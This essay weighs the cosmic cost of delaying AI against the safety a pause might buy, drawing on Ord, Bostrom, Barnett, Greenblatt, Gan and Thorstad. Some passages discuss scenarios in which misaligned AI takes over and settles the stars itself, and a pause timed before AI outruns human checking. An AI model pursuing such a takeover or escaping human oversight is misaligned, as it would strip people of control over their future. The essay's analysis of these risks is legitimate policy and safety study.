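The calculation so far assumes that starting a year earlier means an extra year of using the universe. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord points out that this depends on how humanity ends. He imagines a graph of how well things are going in each year, so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future. If all kinds of progress came a year earlier, the curve would slide one year to the left. Since life has tended to get better, each later year would be better than it would otherwise have been, which is the usual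 economic case for faster progress.

Humanity will end eventually, so the value of speeding up progress by a year depends on whether that also brings the end forward. If the end date is fixed, we lose a year at today's level of value and gain a year at the final level. If the end also comes a year sooner, we lose the year at today's level and gain nothing. Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, which gets you to the great songs sooner but means you hear one fewer song overall.

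Suppose that the next four years would have values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that humanity would then die out. The total is 10. Now move progress forward by a year. With a fixed end date, the four years have values of 2, 3, 4 and 5, which makes 14. With a moving end date, only 2, 3 and 4 remain, which makes 9. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives the general formulas for a small shift:

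- If the end date is fixed, the gain per year of advance is the value of a year at the end minus the value of a year now.
- If the end date moves, the gain is minus the value of a year now.

A delay has the opposite effect, so it is harmful in almost exactly the cases where an advance would be good. If delaying progress by a year also delays humanity's end by a year, humanity gains an extra year at its present level and loses nothing later.

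Ord's examples of ends whose timing doesn't depend on progress are the Sun burning out, an asteroid strike and the eruption of a supervolcano. Ends that could come sooner with faster progress include nuclear war, using up resources too early, and a slow decline as bureaucracy or decadence builds up. He doesn't try to settle which kind is more likely, but he criticizes advocates of progress for rarely asking. He stresses that he isn't arguing against progress itself.

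In the astronomical waste argument, a civilization that starts earlier gets more out of the galaxies and stars, because galaxies recede and stars burn at the same rate regardless of progress on Earth. Ord treats Bostrom's argument as a case where humanity grows to its full size sooner while the stars still burn out on their old schedule. Civilization then gains an extra year at its peak, which could be worth vastly more than a year today.

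Humanity may bring about its own end long before the stars burn out. If a future AI would destroy civilization soon after it was built, whatever the date, then building it a year earlier would take a year of life from the people alive and gain no time among the stars. In that case, the starlight wasted each second doesn't measure the loss from delay, because nobody would have been there to use it.

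Nobody knows whether the end will come at a fixed date, but an advocate of speed has a good reply. Ord notes that if the final years were ten times as good as present ones, a 10 percent chance of a fixed end would be enough to make faster progress good on average. In general, the chance must exceed the value of a year now divided by the value of a year at the end. If a year of galactic civilization were worth a trillion of ours, even a one-in-a-trillion chance would be enough. Ord considers this a promising way to save the case for progress, and I think it works for the narrow question he asks. But it doesn't help an advocate of faster AI much, because it assumes that the chance of reaching the good future stays the same. The expected gain is also a small share of the future's total value, at c multiplied by the chance of a fixed end.

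Some dangers fit neither pattern exactly. Humanity might face some risk each year it remains vulnerable, for example while it has large nuclear arsenals and no way to survive their use. Ord observes that advancing progress by a year could spare humanity one year of that risk, which might make faster progress worthwhile even if all the later dangers came sooner. Faster progress does not avoid the danger of taking a particular step, such as building the first AI more capable than humans, because that danger is present whenever humanity takes the step.

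Ord's model also shifts all progress together, from medicine to moral norms, whereas a pause would delay AI while other things continued. He calls this kind of reordering differential progress, and suggests that even if advancing everything is bad, it might still be good to advance moral and institutional progress while delaying some technologies. His formulas for a uniform shift can't be used to tell whether a particular pause would help, because the benefit would come from what people achieved during the delay.

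### What would make c much larger

As a fraction of the future's total value, Ord's gain for a fixed end date is roughly one over the future's length in years, provided most years are about as good as the last one. The fraction is much larger if the best years all come right at the end. If value grew by 2 percent a year until a fixed end date, starting a year late would lose about 2 percent of the future's total value, however long the future lasted.

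Ord doubts that value could grow like this for very long. The resources of a civilization spreading through space grow roughly with the cube of the time it has been traveling, because it fills a growing sphere. If value grew in proportion to resources until a fixed end, c would be about four divided by the length of the future in years, which is still tiny if the future lasts for billions of years.

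Steep time discounting has a far bigger effect. A discount rate of 1 percent a year makes c about 1 in 100, which is fifty million times Ord's figure. Even a rate of one part in a million per year would make c about 5,000 times his figure. At any ordinary rate, nearly all of the loss from delay comes from discounting rather than from receding galaxies. But discounting also makes distant galaxies practically worthless today, so nobody can use it to raise c and still appeal to the value of trillions of stars.

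Ord rejects discounting of this kind. He accepts that economists have good reasons to discount money, for instance because people in the future may be richer and gain less from an extra dollar, but argues that these reasons don't apply to welfare itself. He also cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when a benefit arrived if it went to others, such as their children or a future generation. He argues that if faster progress brings the end closer, discounting can justify it only by ignoring what the people at the end lose.

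A short future also raises c. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* estimates that humanity has roughly 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species. If the end date were fixed, a year's delay would waste about 1 part in 200,000 of that future. With a million years left, it would waste about 1 part in a million. Either way, a year would matter much more relative to safety than it would in a longer future.

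Even if the future will probably be short, c can still be very small. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that humanity dies out within a few thousand years and a 10 percent chance that it lasts for five billion. The expected length is still about 500 million years, so c is about 1 in 500 million even if no year is ever better than the present one. For c to reach 1 in a million, the chance of the long future would have to be only about 1 in 5,000. If the years of that long future were also far better than ours, as Bostrom expects, they would make up most of the expected value, and c would fall back toward 1 in 5 billion.

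## Whether slower AI would postpone cosmic expansion

Accelerationists who argue from lost years assume that if AI arrives a year late, expansion into space also starts a year late. Let k be the share of an AI delay that carries over to expansion. If a one-year pause makes the first ships to other stars leave six months late, k is 0.5. A pause of T years reduces the future's value by a fraction k·c·T, where c is the share lost for each year that expansion starts late, about 1 in 10 billion.

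### When AI sets the date

If expansion has to wait for AI, and everything after AI takes a fixed amount of time, k is 1. The best reason to expect this is that settling other stars would take far more industry than exists today, and industry needs workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) estimates how fast the economy could grow if AI did all the work, using robots for the physical part. Using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, he calculates that output would double roughly every year if the economy put its output back into expanding industry. Today's economy can't grow this fast because there aren't enough workers to staff the extra factories.

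Growth would start more slowly, since few of the robots exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. If total energy use followed that course and then doubled every year, it would reach 500 times today's level, Type I on the Kardashev scale, about 13 years after the AI arrived. If the AI came a year later, every step would come about a year later. Ordinary growth of 3 percent during that year would make the starting economy slightly bigger, but this would save only about two weeks.

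Binder's calculation covers industry on Earth and leaves out rockets and interstellar probes. It also shows only what an automated economy could do. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), on the EA Forum objects that the analysis tells us very little about how likely such growth is.

### Catching up after a pause

A pause in AI development can delay progress by less time than the pause lasts. If chip factories keep running during the pause, developers resume with more computing power than they had when they stopped, and they progress faster than they otherwise would have.

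The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, has a model that allows a calculation of how much time they make up. It covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. Without a pause, this takes 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months, but there are diminishing returns, so the capacity to do research doubles only once a year. If a pause of d months begins in month s, the whole period lasts L months, where

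2^(L/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(s/12) × (2^(d/12) − 1)

The last term is the research that developers miss during the pause and have to make up afterward. For a one-year pause at the start, the right-hand side is 2.83 + 1 = 3.83, which makes L about 23 months. The stronger AI therefore arrives only five months late.

| Pause | Delay to the stronger AI | k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year, at the start | 5 months | 0.44 |
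| 1 year, beginning in month 12 | 9 months | 0.77 |
| 5 years, at the start | 43 months | 0.72 |
| 10 years, at the start | 102 months | 0.85 |

Catching up can save at most the time the remaining work would have taken, which here is no more than 18 months, so k is close to 1 for a long pause. Gan's inputs are illustrative, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

Developers might also choose not to catch up. Gan considers a lab that spends a year on safety research and then follows its old schedule, using the extra computing power for more safety work. Every later step comes exactly a year late, so k is 1. Whether a rapid catch-up would be dangerous is separate from how much time it would save.

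A lot depends on what the pause covers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In the model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of this task length. A pause that also stopped chip production would leave developers without new hardware to help them catch up afterwards. If the factories and research teams took years to rebuild, k could exceed 1.

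Improvements in AI methods can also accumulate during a pause. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how much computing power past improvements required and concludes that limiting computing power alone probably wouldn't slow them dramatically. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, the computation needed to train an AI to a given level has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued during a one-year pause, developers would need only a third as much computation to reach the same level afterward. Far fewer improvements would accumulate under a ban like the one Bostrom attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop research on AI algorithms as well as large computing projects.

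### When something else sets the date

Expansion also needs energy, factories, launch capacity, a working probe and perhaps political agreement. But one of these requirements reduces k only if it would delay expansion regardless of when AI arrives.

Suppose advanced AI arrives in 2035 and then needs 20 years to build the industry and design the probes, so expansion starts in 2055. If the AI arrives in 2036 instead, expansion starts in 2056. Each year of delay in AI therefore delays expansion by k = 1 year, however long construction takes. Now suppose governments will not agree on who may settle which stars until 2080, whatever happens with AI. Expansion then starts in 2080 whether the AI arrives in 2035 or 2036, so k is zero.

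Most of the physical bottlenecks people mention are like the construction work in this example. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that a shortage of high-precision reducers (gears that let a robot's joints move accurately) limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. New factories also take time to build. If companies expand production only once capable AI creates the demand, a pause also delays that expansion. If they expand it during the pause, more robots are available when capable AI arrives, and k falls. If Verdon is right that people need AI to master nuclear fusion and make Mars habitable, those problems keep k high.

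The need for political agreement is a more plausible bottleneck that doesn't depend on AI. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, notes that Ord has argued for a "long reflection" before humanity takes on ambitious and irreversible projects. If people spent centuries deciding what to do with the galaxies, getting AI a year later might not matter, though it would if they needed AI's help to decide.

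Nobody knows which constraint will determine when expansion begins, so it's reasonable to average over the possibilities. If there is a 70 percent chance that AI sets the date and a 30 percent chance that something unrelated does, k is 0.7. The exact value matters little because the loss from an ordinary delay is tiny either way.

### If misaligned AI takes over

An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to settle the stars, but a misaligned AI that took over could settle them itself. Almost any large goal would give it a use for more energy and material, so it might expand on the same schedule as humans would have.

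Expansion might even start sooner after an AI takeover. Binder estimates that an automated economy would double about every 12 months if it reinvested all its output, compared with every 20 months if it reinvested half and spent the rest on people. Reaching Type I would take roughly nine doublings, so an AI that spent nothing on people would get there about six years sooner. Someone who cared only about when expansion starts would have to count this in favor of the takeover.

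The more sensible conclusion is that an early start matters only if the future it leads to is worth having. If a future run by misaligned AI would be worthless, postponing it loses nothing, so a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover would make the expected loss from a short delay a fifth lower than k·c·T. If that future would be as valuable as a human one, the full loss from delay applies, but a takeover would not be a cosmic loss. An accelerationist who includes the value of the AI's future in the loss from delay must also include it when estimating the loss from a takeover.

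### A pause that never ends

All these costs are tiny because they assume that the pause ends. Let q be the chance that a pause leads to humanity never expanding at all. As a share of the value the future would otherwise have, its expected cost is approximately

k·c·T + q

The first term is the loss from starting late. The second term isn't multiplied by c because a permanent halt loses everything. Strictly, the first term should also be multiplied by 1 − q, but this makes little difference when q is small.

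With c at 1 in 10 billion and k at 1, a delay of 10,000 years loses one millionth of the future. A one-in-a-million chance of the delay becoming permanent carries the same expected loss, so if k is any lower, the risk of permanence outweighs the lost time. For the five-year pause in the table, the loss from delay, k·c·T, is about 3.6 in 10 billion. If that pause had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss from permanence would be nearly three million times the loss from delay.

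It's easy to overestimate q, which should include only the extra chance of permanence that the pause creates, since a race to build AI could also end in a regime that stops all progress. An indefinite pause isn't necessarily permanent, and if it ended after 1,000 years, the delay itself would lose only about 1 part in 10 million of the future. Even a permanent ban on advanced AI wouldn't prevent expansion forever if people could eventually reach the stars without it. If that took them 10,000 extra years, the delay would lose one millionth of the future, provided they survived that long.

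### Why a pause might become permanent

Barnett gives the most detailed argument that a pause might last much longer than its supporters intend. He puts the chance at between 10 and 50 percent that society will adopt legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He sees three ways this could happen:

- Governments could ban AI outright, as many have banned human cloning.
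- They could keep extending a temporary pause. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a complete phase-out.
- They could regulate so strictly that the rules amount to a ban, as has more or less happened to new nuclear plants in the United States.

Barnett thinks a ban would naturally be extended, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI is safe, and a requirement to prove it could go unmet for decades. People who fear losing their jobs might also want to keep the ban. The more chips and ideas pile up during the ban, the more sudden progress would be after a restart, which gives cautious governments another reason to delay restarting.

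Bostrom describes how a pause could go on forever even though nobody wants it to. Someone who has decided to swim may hesitate at the edge of cold water, and hesitate again each time they return. Governments could keep delaying AI in the same way. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and their successors would then be healthy enough to prefer the same.

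Enforcement also risks creating the permanent world authority that Verdon fears. *AI pause will likely backfire*, another essay from the same debate as Barnett's, raises the same concern. Barnett adds that enforcement would get harder over time because training AI keeps getting cheaper. Even if a ban made chips about ten times as expensive, he estimates that technical progress could bring the price back down in a decade. Eventually the authority might have to monitor ordinary computers and research. But he doesn't find it particularly plausible that such a regime would last until some other disaster ended humanity.

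Some supporters of a ban accept part of this argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that enforcement has to be global, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Supporters of the agreement therefore need to explain how the enforcers would eventually give up their power.

Barnett estimates a 10 to 50 percent chance of restrictions lasting over ten years. That is not an estimate of q, the chance that restrictions permanently end expansion, but q could be a tiny fraction of it and still matter. If such restrictions had a 10 percent chance of happening, and one in 1,000 of them permanently ended expansion, q would be 1 in 10,000, and the expected loss would equal that from a million years of delay.

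### Why a pause might end

The best reply to Barnett is that the temptation to break a ban never goes away. Binder argues that any country allowing robots and AI would be vastly richer within a few years, so some country would eventually allow them. Barnett's claim that a long pause would take a police state depends on this temptation. But the temptation also makes a permanent pause less likely, because governments may well give up the pause rather than build a police state. A commenter under his essay makes this point and concludes that a pause would raise the risk of global totalitarianism only slightly. Barnett answers that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, so totalitarian government is not far-fetched. This is a fair warning about individual countries, but a permanent halt would need a regime that controls all of them and never collapses.

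*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how an agreement between two rival countries to pause AI could break down. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. Two years later, it would need less than six months, because chips keep accumulating. The other country then has less time to notice and respond, so it must spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, or after 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on assumptions about what each country values, but they suggest that a voluntary pause may be more likely to end too soon than to last forever. If a treaty also limited chips, the time needed to catch up would shrink more slowly, which would make the treaty more durable and also harder to escape.

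Supporters can also design a pause to be reversible. A sunset clause ends it on a fixed date unless governments renew it, so indecision doesn't prolong it. Governments can still extend the deadline, as Germany's experience shows, but they would have to do so openly. Many proposals instead end the pause when some condition is met. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would lift its moratorium once there is justified confidence that advanced AI won't cause a catastrophe, and would allow a growing range of safer AI in the meantime. Plan A, a proposal for a pause agreed between the United States and China, has a restart date of 2040 in its scenario, but Rodriguez and Cox point out that it lets the pause continue indefinitely if researchers still don't know how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Such a condition protects better against restarting too early, but it leaves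 q higher than a fixed end date would.

Barnett lists both pauses that ended fairly quickly, such as the voluntary 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms, and bans that have lasted, such as those on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests. None of these is a close match for AI. Few countries would get rich by cloning people, so the lasting bans never faced the kind of pressure that a ban on AI would.

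The risk that a pause becomes permanent therefore depends heavily on the kind of pause. Bostrom thinks it is lowest when a leading developer uses part of its lead for extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He considers a government moratorium riskier, especially if it grows out of a popular movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. He thinks a tightly enforced global prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, since AI development couldn't continue anywhere.

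### Which accelerationist claims survive

Accelerationists are probably right that a pause would postpone cosmic expansion, though a short one might do so by only a few months. They are wrong to treat this delay as a large loss compared with the value of the whole future. Their argument that a pause might never end is much stronger, because even a small chance of a permanent pause outweighs a delay of thousands of years. This argument applies most to a global ban with powerful enforcers and no end date, and very little to a developer that delays a release by six months.

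Going faster also may not be the best way to avoid a permanent halt. Germany's moratorium followed an accident. If rushed development caused an AI disaster that people survived, the public might demand a far stricter and longer ban than governments would agree to beforehand. An accelerationist who worries about a permanent halt has to subtract that risk from q.

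## How much risk reduction would justify a year of delay

A temporary pause would waste only a tiny share of the cosmic future, so on the impersonal view it is worthwhile even if it makes AI only very slightly safer. The required improvement is much larger once we count the other harms of waiting, such as the deaths of people alive now and the chance of some other catastrophe in the meantime.

### The break-even formula

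Let p be the chance of a good future if AI development goes ahead without a pause, and V the value of that future. The expected value of going ahead is p·V. A pause of T years reduces the value of the good future to V(1 − k·c·T), where c is the share lost for each year that expansion starts late and k is the part of an AI delay that carries over to expansion. Suppose the pause also raises the chance of the good future from p to p + Δ. The pause is worth having if

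(p + Δ)(1 − k·c·T) > p

When the share lost is small, this is very nearly the same as

Δ / p > k·c·T

So the pause is worthwhile if the gain in the chance of a good future, divided by that chance, exceeds the share of the future lost. V cancels out, as it did in Bostrom's argument.

The break-even rate is the cut in existential risk, in percentage points, that would exactly offset one year of delay. It equals 100·p·k·c. If p is 80 percent, k is 1 and c is 1 in 10 billion, the break-even rate is 0.000000008 of a percentage point. The rate falls in proportion to p, so it is half as large if p is 40 percent, because the delay then postpones a future that is only half as likely to happen.

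The formula can be rearranged to give the longest delay that a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would justify, which is 0.01 / (p·k·c) years. Bostrom's figure of over 10 million years follows if p and k are close to 1 and c is below 1 in a billion. If c is 1 in 10 billion, one point justifies a delay of 100 million years. Ord's c of 1 in 5 billion gives 50 million.

To be justified, a ten-year pause would need to cut existential risk by only a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Nobody can estimate a policy's effect on that risk nearly so precisely. For someone who takes the impersonal view and worries only about lost stars, the practical question is therefore whether a pause would raise or lower the risk.

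### The danger of waiting

This assumes that nothing else goes wrong during the pause. But humanity also runs a background hazard, the yearly chance of a catastrophe or a lasting turn for the worse while it waits for advanced AI. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end civilization before anyone builds the safer AI. If this hazard is h per year, and q is the chance that the pause leads to humanity never expanding at all, the condition becomes approximately

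Δ / p > k·c·T + h·T + q

Here Δ is the increase in the chance that things go well once people build the AI, and h and q account for the ways they might never build it.

The hazard is almost certainly far larger than c. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at 1 in 10,000 over the next century. That is about one in a million per year, or 10,000 times c. He thinks human-made dangers are much greater.

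The government in the earlier example can build AI now with an 80 percent chance of a good future, or a year later with an 80.1 percent chance. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, waiting gives a chance of 80.1 × 0.999, or about 80.02 percent, so it is still slightly better than building now. At 0.2 percent a year, waiting gives only about 79.94 percent, so the government should build now.

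The hazard is a reason to hurry only if life after AI would be much safer or much better than life now. Otherwise, humanity faces the same dangers whichever year it builds AI and loses nothing by waiting.

### The rates people state

Grace (2025) argues in *Winning the power to lose* that people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down mostly want the same outcome but disagree about the facts. She compares accelerationists who get their way to a dog that escapes its owner and runs onto the road, where the traffic determines whether it ends up better off. Several commenters replied that values differ too, and some stated how large a cut in risk would justify delaying AI by a year.

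The simplest answer came from Logan Riggs, who started from the fact that about 1 percent of the world's people die each year. If AI would prevent those deaths, a year's delay would let 1 percent of people die, which is as bad as a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He would therefore want a year's delay to cut the risk by a full percentage point. This calculation includes only people alive today and weighs them equally. Riggs agreed with another commenter, Michael Dickens, that valuing future people would drastically lower the figure. He also thought someone who cared mostly about their own young children should accept a year's delay for a reduction of 0.1 points, or perhaps 0.02, because children rarely die.

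Riggs's rate favors acceleration because it is based on the assumption that AI would prevent nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived. Applying the rate repeatedly would also have an alarming result. A society that took a 1 percent risk of extinction a hundred times, each time to bring progress forward by a year, would have a 63 percent chance of dying out. Someone who counts only people now alive could reply that almost all of them will be dead in a century anyway.

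Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave two rates in the thread under Grace's essay. All things considered, he would accept a year of delay if it cut existential risk by about 0.1 percentage points. If the only harm from delay were the deaths of people who would otherwise have lived, he would accept a cut of 0.002 points. The difference comes from the chance of a shock during the delay, such as a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic, after which people might develop AI under much worse government. He puts that chance at roughly 1 percent a year. If such a shock raised the risk from AI by ten points, each year of delay would add 0.1 points of expected risk.

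Oliver Habryka, another commenter, thought 0.1 points was far too high for society as a whole. He said he would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted a 0.1 percent risk of extinction to get AI a year sooner, and guessed that society would endorse a level closer to 0.01 percent. Greenblatt answered that governments already seem to accept large risks from nuclear weapons that they could reduce at some cost. He added that people may object more to creating a risk by speeding up than to leaving one in place by failing to slow down. Once Habryka understood that the 0.1 included the chance of outside shocks, he agreed it made sense. Greenblatt's figure for the direct trade between extinction and a year of AI's benefits was 0.002 points, which is stricter than Habryka's guess of 0.01.

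Barnett, who warned that a pause might never end, puts the common-sense rate closer to 1 point than to 0.1. He infers this from the fact that people spend heavily on health care and very little on preventing extinction, governments run up debt, and birth rates are falling. Greenblatt objected that people also spend very little on slowing aging, which by the same reasoning would imply that they don't much mind dying of old age. Barnett replied that much of ordinary medicine treats the diseases of old age, and Greenblatt partly accepted this. Spending is weak evidence either way, since few voters or patients have had to choose between a small risk of extinction and a year of medical progress.

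In January 2026, Barnett said he would clearly accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay to cut it by one point. His break-even rate is therefore between 0.1 and 10 points per year of delay. He says a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths that faster medicine might have prevented. About 60 million people now die each year from all causes, so 600 million would be a better estimate, but this is still far more than the 80 million expected deaths that a one-point cut would prevent among eight billion people.

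| Whose rate | Cut in risk that repays a year, in percentage points | Who counts | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal view, cosmic loss only | 0.00000001 | Everyone who might ever exist | Galaxies and starlight lost |
| Greenblatt, deaths only | 0.002 | Living and future people | Deaths during the delay |
| Habryka's guess about society | 0.01 | Whoever society cares about | Unwillingness to risk extinction |
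| Greenblatt, all things considered | 0.1 | Living and future people | Wars, pandemics and other shocks |
| Greenblatt, living people only | About 0.8 | People alive today | Deaths during the delay |
| Riggs | 1 | People alive today, equally | 1 percent of people die each year |
| Barnett's guess about common sense | Nearer 1 than 0.1 | Mainly people alive today | Spending on health and on extinction risk |
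| Barnett's own brackets | Between 0.1 and 10 | Mainly people alive today | Medicine and prosperity delayed |

Greenblatt's figure for living people comes from his guess that an AI takeover would be about as bad for them as three-fifths of them dying. If a year's delay is as bad as 0.5 percent of them dying, the risk of takeover must fall by 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.8 percentage points, to make up for it. The rates in the table cover different events. Barnett's brackets are for extinction, while Greenblatt's first two rates are for existential catastrophe, which people might survive. He suggests this could change the answer by a factor of two for someone who cares only about current lives, which is small next to the other differences.

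### Why the rates are so far apart

Riggs's rate is a hundred million times the rate from cosmic loss alone. Most of this gap depends on W, which is how many times worse an existential catastrophe is than the deaths of everyone now alive. If a share m of living people die during a year's delay, their deaths add about m / W to the break-even rate.

Riggs counts only living people, so W is 1 and the rate is about 1 point. Greenblatt puts m at 0.7 percent, and his rate of 0.002 points implies that W is about 350, which means he treats the loss of humanity's whole future as about 350 times as bad as the deaths of everyone on Earth. That is moderate compared with a strict utilitarian's W, which would be around 10^30 if the future could hold 10^40 lives. At that value, the deaths during a year of delay would matter even less than the stars lost in that year.

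Greenblatt says he doesn't go that far because he gives some weight to common-sense ethics. Once someone gives living people any substantial extra weight, those people's deaths matter far more to the choice than the galaxies that drift out of reach.

The background hazard doesn't depend on W in this way. A nuclear war that ended civilization during a pause would destroy the same future as an AI catastrophe, so one percentage point of either risk roughly offsets one point of the other, no matter whose lives are counted. Someone who cares about all future people and thinks the hazard is 0.1 percent a year should therefore accept a year's delay only if it cuts AI risk by about 0.1 points or more. That is ten million times the reduction needed to offset cosmic loss alone. The case for a pause that makes AI much safer is still strong, but this threshold rules out waiting millions of years to cut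 the risk by one point.

These disagreements matter only if the risk reduction from a year's delay falls between the rates. If a year's pause would cut the risk by two percentage points, Greenblatt, Habryka and Riggs should all support it. Barnett might too, since two points falls within his brackets. He told Greenblatt that their main disagreement was probably about facts, because he doubts that a delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount.

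### Thorstad's objection

On the impersonal view, safety is extremely valuable because the future might last for billions of years. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this in *High risk, low reward*. Many people who want to reduce existential risk think it is high, perhaps 20 percent a century. Thorstad points out that if it stays that high, humanity probably won't last long, so surviving one danger gains much less than they suppose.

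His simplest model gives every century the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20 percent in every century, the expected value of the future is only four centuries' worth, compared with nearly a thousand at 0.1 percent. A policy that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged gains f·v, where v is the value of one century. Even removing this century's risk completely would therefore gain only one century's worth of value. Halving this century's risk from 20 to 10 percent is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2 to 1 percent, because the larger cut protects a future that is expected to be shorter.

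Suppose humanity faces a 0.2 percent chance of extinction every year, forever, which is about 18 percent a century. Its expected future is then 1 / 0.002, or 500 years. Raising the chance of surviving the arrival of AI by one percentage point adds 1 percent of that, which would justify about five years of delay. That is a long delay for one point, but far shorter than the millions of years in Bostrom's argument.

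Even if civilization expands rapidly, reducing risk this century has astronomical value only if the risk stays low for a very long time. Thorstad considers a civilization that spreads through space in all directions, so that the value of each century grows with the cube of the time elapsed. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 60 times as much as the present century if the risk is 20 percent a century, and 75 billion times as much if it is 0.02 percent.

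This is a serious objection to the claim that reducing existential risk is vastly more important than helping people alive today. It matters less to the choice between speed and safety, because a short future reduces the loss from delay as well as the gain from safety. With a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, a year's delay loses about 0.2 percent of the future after AI, so a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk makes up for about five years of delay, provided that life after AI would be much better than life now. This holds whether that future would last 500 years or five billion.

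A short future does make the people who die during the delay more important to the calculation. Suppose 60 million people die in a year and AI medicine would have given each of them 30 more years, or 1.8 billion years of life in total. If humanity can expect to last 500 years with eight billion people alive at a time, that loss is about 0.045 percent of all future years of life. The delay would then have to cut risk by about 0.045 percentage points to make up for these deaths alone. If the future held 10^40 lives, these deaths would hardly affect the result.

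### If the danger passes

The usual reply is that the danger won't last. Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which people have gained the power to destroy themselves but not the wisdom to handle it. If humanity gets through this period, the risk might fall to a very low level and stay there.

Thorstad agrees that this would rescue the argument if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterward is very low. The table gives some of the results in *High risk, low reward* for a policy that cuts this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent, measured in multiples of the present century's value.

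| Risk per century afterward | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He illustrates the first condition with someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on getting through it. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

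Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. People who hope that humanity will grow wiser tend to be vague about how. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose, but Thorstad replies that the worst dangers come from new technology and that new safety technology can be dangerous too. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but not from a misaligned AI that could follow them there. Thorstad grants that a civilization spread over many light years would be safer, though he expects spreading that far to take many millennia.

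These are good reasons not to assume that the danger will pass. But Thorstad explicitly leaves aside the possibility that AI itself would end the danger, for instance by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every other risk. That possibility matters most here, since many people on both sides of the AI debate think that superintelligence could solve problems that humans can't. An authority with that much power could also become a permanent tyranny.

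A modest chance that the danger will pass and leave humanity a very long future is enough to support the reply, as it was for the estimate of c. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that, once humanity has safely built advanced AI, the yearly risk of extinction falls to one in a billion. The expected future is then at least 100 million years, and raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point adds at least a million expected years.

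An advocate of delay who gives this reply also has to account for the added risk of staying in the dangerous period for longer. If the hazard before AI is 0.2 percent a year, each year of waiting loses 200,000 of those 100 million expected years. One percentage point of extra safety adds a million expected years, so it would justify a delay of only about five years.

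## How much risk a delay removes and when waiting stops paying

Greenblatt would accept a one-year delay if it cut existential risk by about 0.1 percentage points, and Barnett would want a bigger cut. They disagree even more about how much risk a delay would remove. In the discussion under Grace's essay, Greenblatt estimated that a well-timed two-year pause could remove a third to a half of the risk of an AI takeover. Barnett doubted that even a long, well-timed pause would remove more than a tiny amount.

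A delay reduces risk only if people learn something during it. Gan distinguishes the risk of moving to a stronger AI, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the risk of having an AI of a given ability in use. If developers make the same progress over more months, they take the same risky steps and also spend longer exposed to the AI they already have. A slowdown in which nobody learned anything would therefore make a catastrophe slightly more likely. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, gives the basic reason to expect learning, which is that making AI safe takes time and developers need enough of it at each stage.

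### Greenblatt's two-year pause

Greenblatt would pause when AI can do all the work of safety research but is not yet far beyond human experts. Developers would stop raising AI's general ability, but they could keep selling their existing models and perhaps make them cheaper and faster.

Greenblatt chose that moment because he fears that without a pause, once AI can automate AI research, developers might go from roughly human-level systems to vastly superhuman ones in less than a year, possibly less than four months. They would have only a few months to use capable AI for safety work before handing it to systems whose results no human could check. He guesses that safety would get about 7 percent of the effort during those months. A two-year pause could raise this to 70 percent and last about ten times as long, so safety would get roughly 100 times as much work.

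His estimate of the benefit is modest by comparison. A hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings, so the risk would halve if each doubling removed only a tenth of what remained. He puts the chance of a takeover at 30 percent if someone builds AI powerful enough to transform the world. Cutting that by a third to a half would remove 10 to 15 percentage points, or 5 to 7.5 points for each year of delay, which is at least 50 times the reduction he would require to accept the delay.

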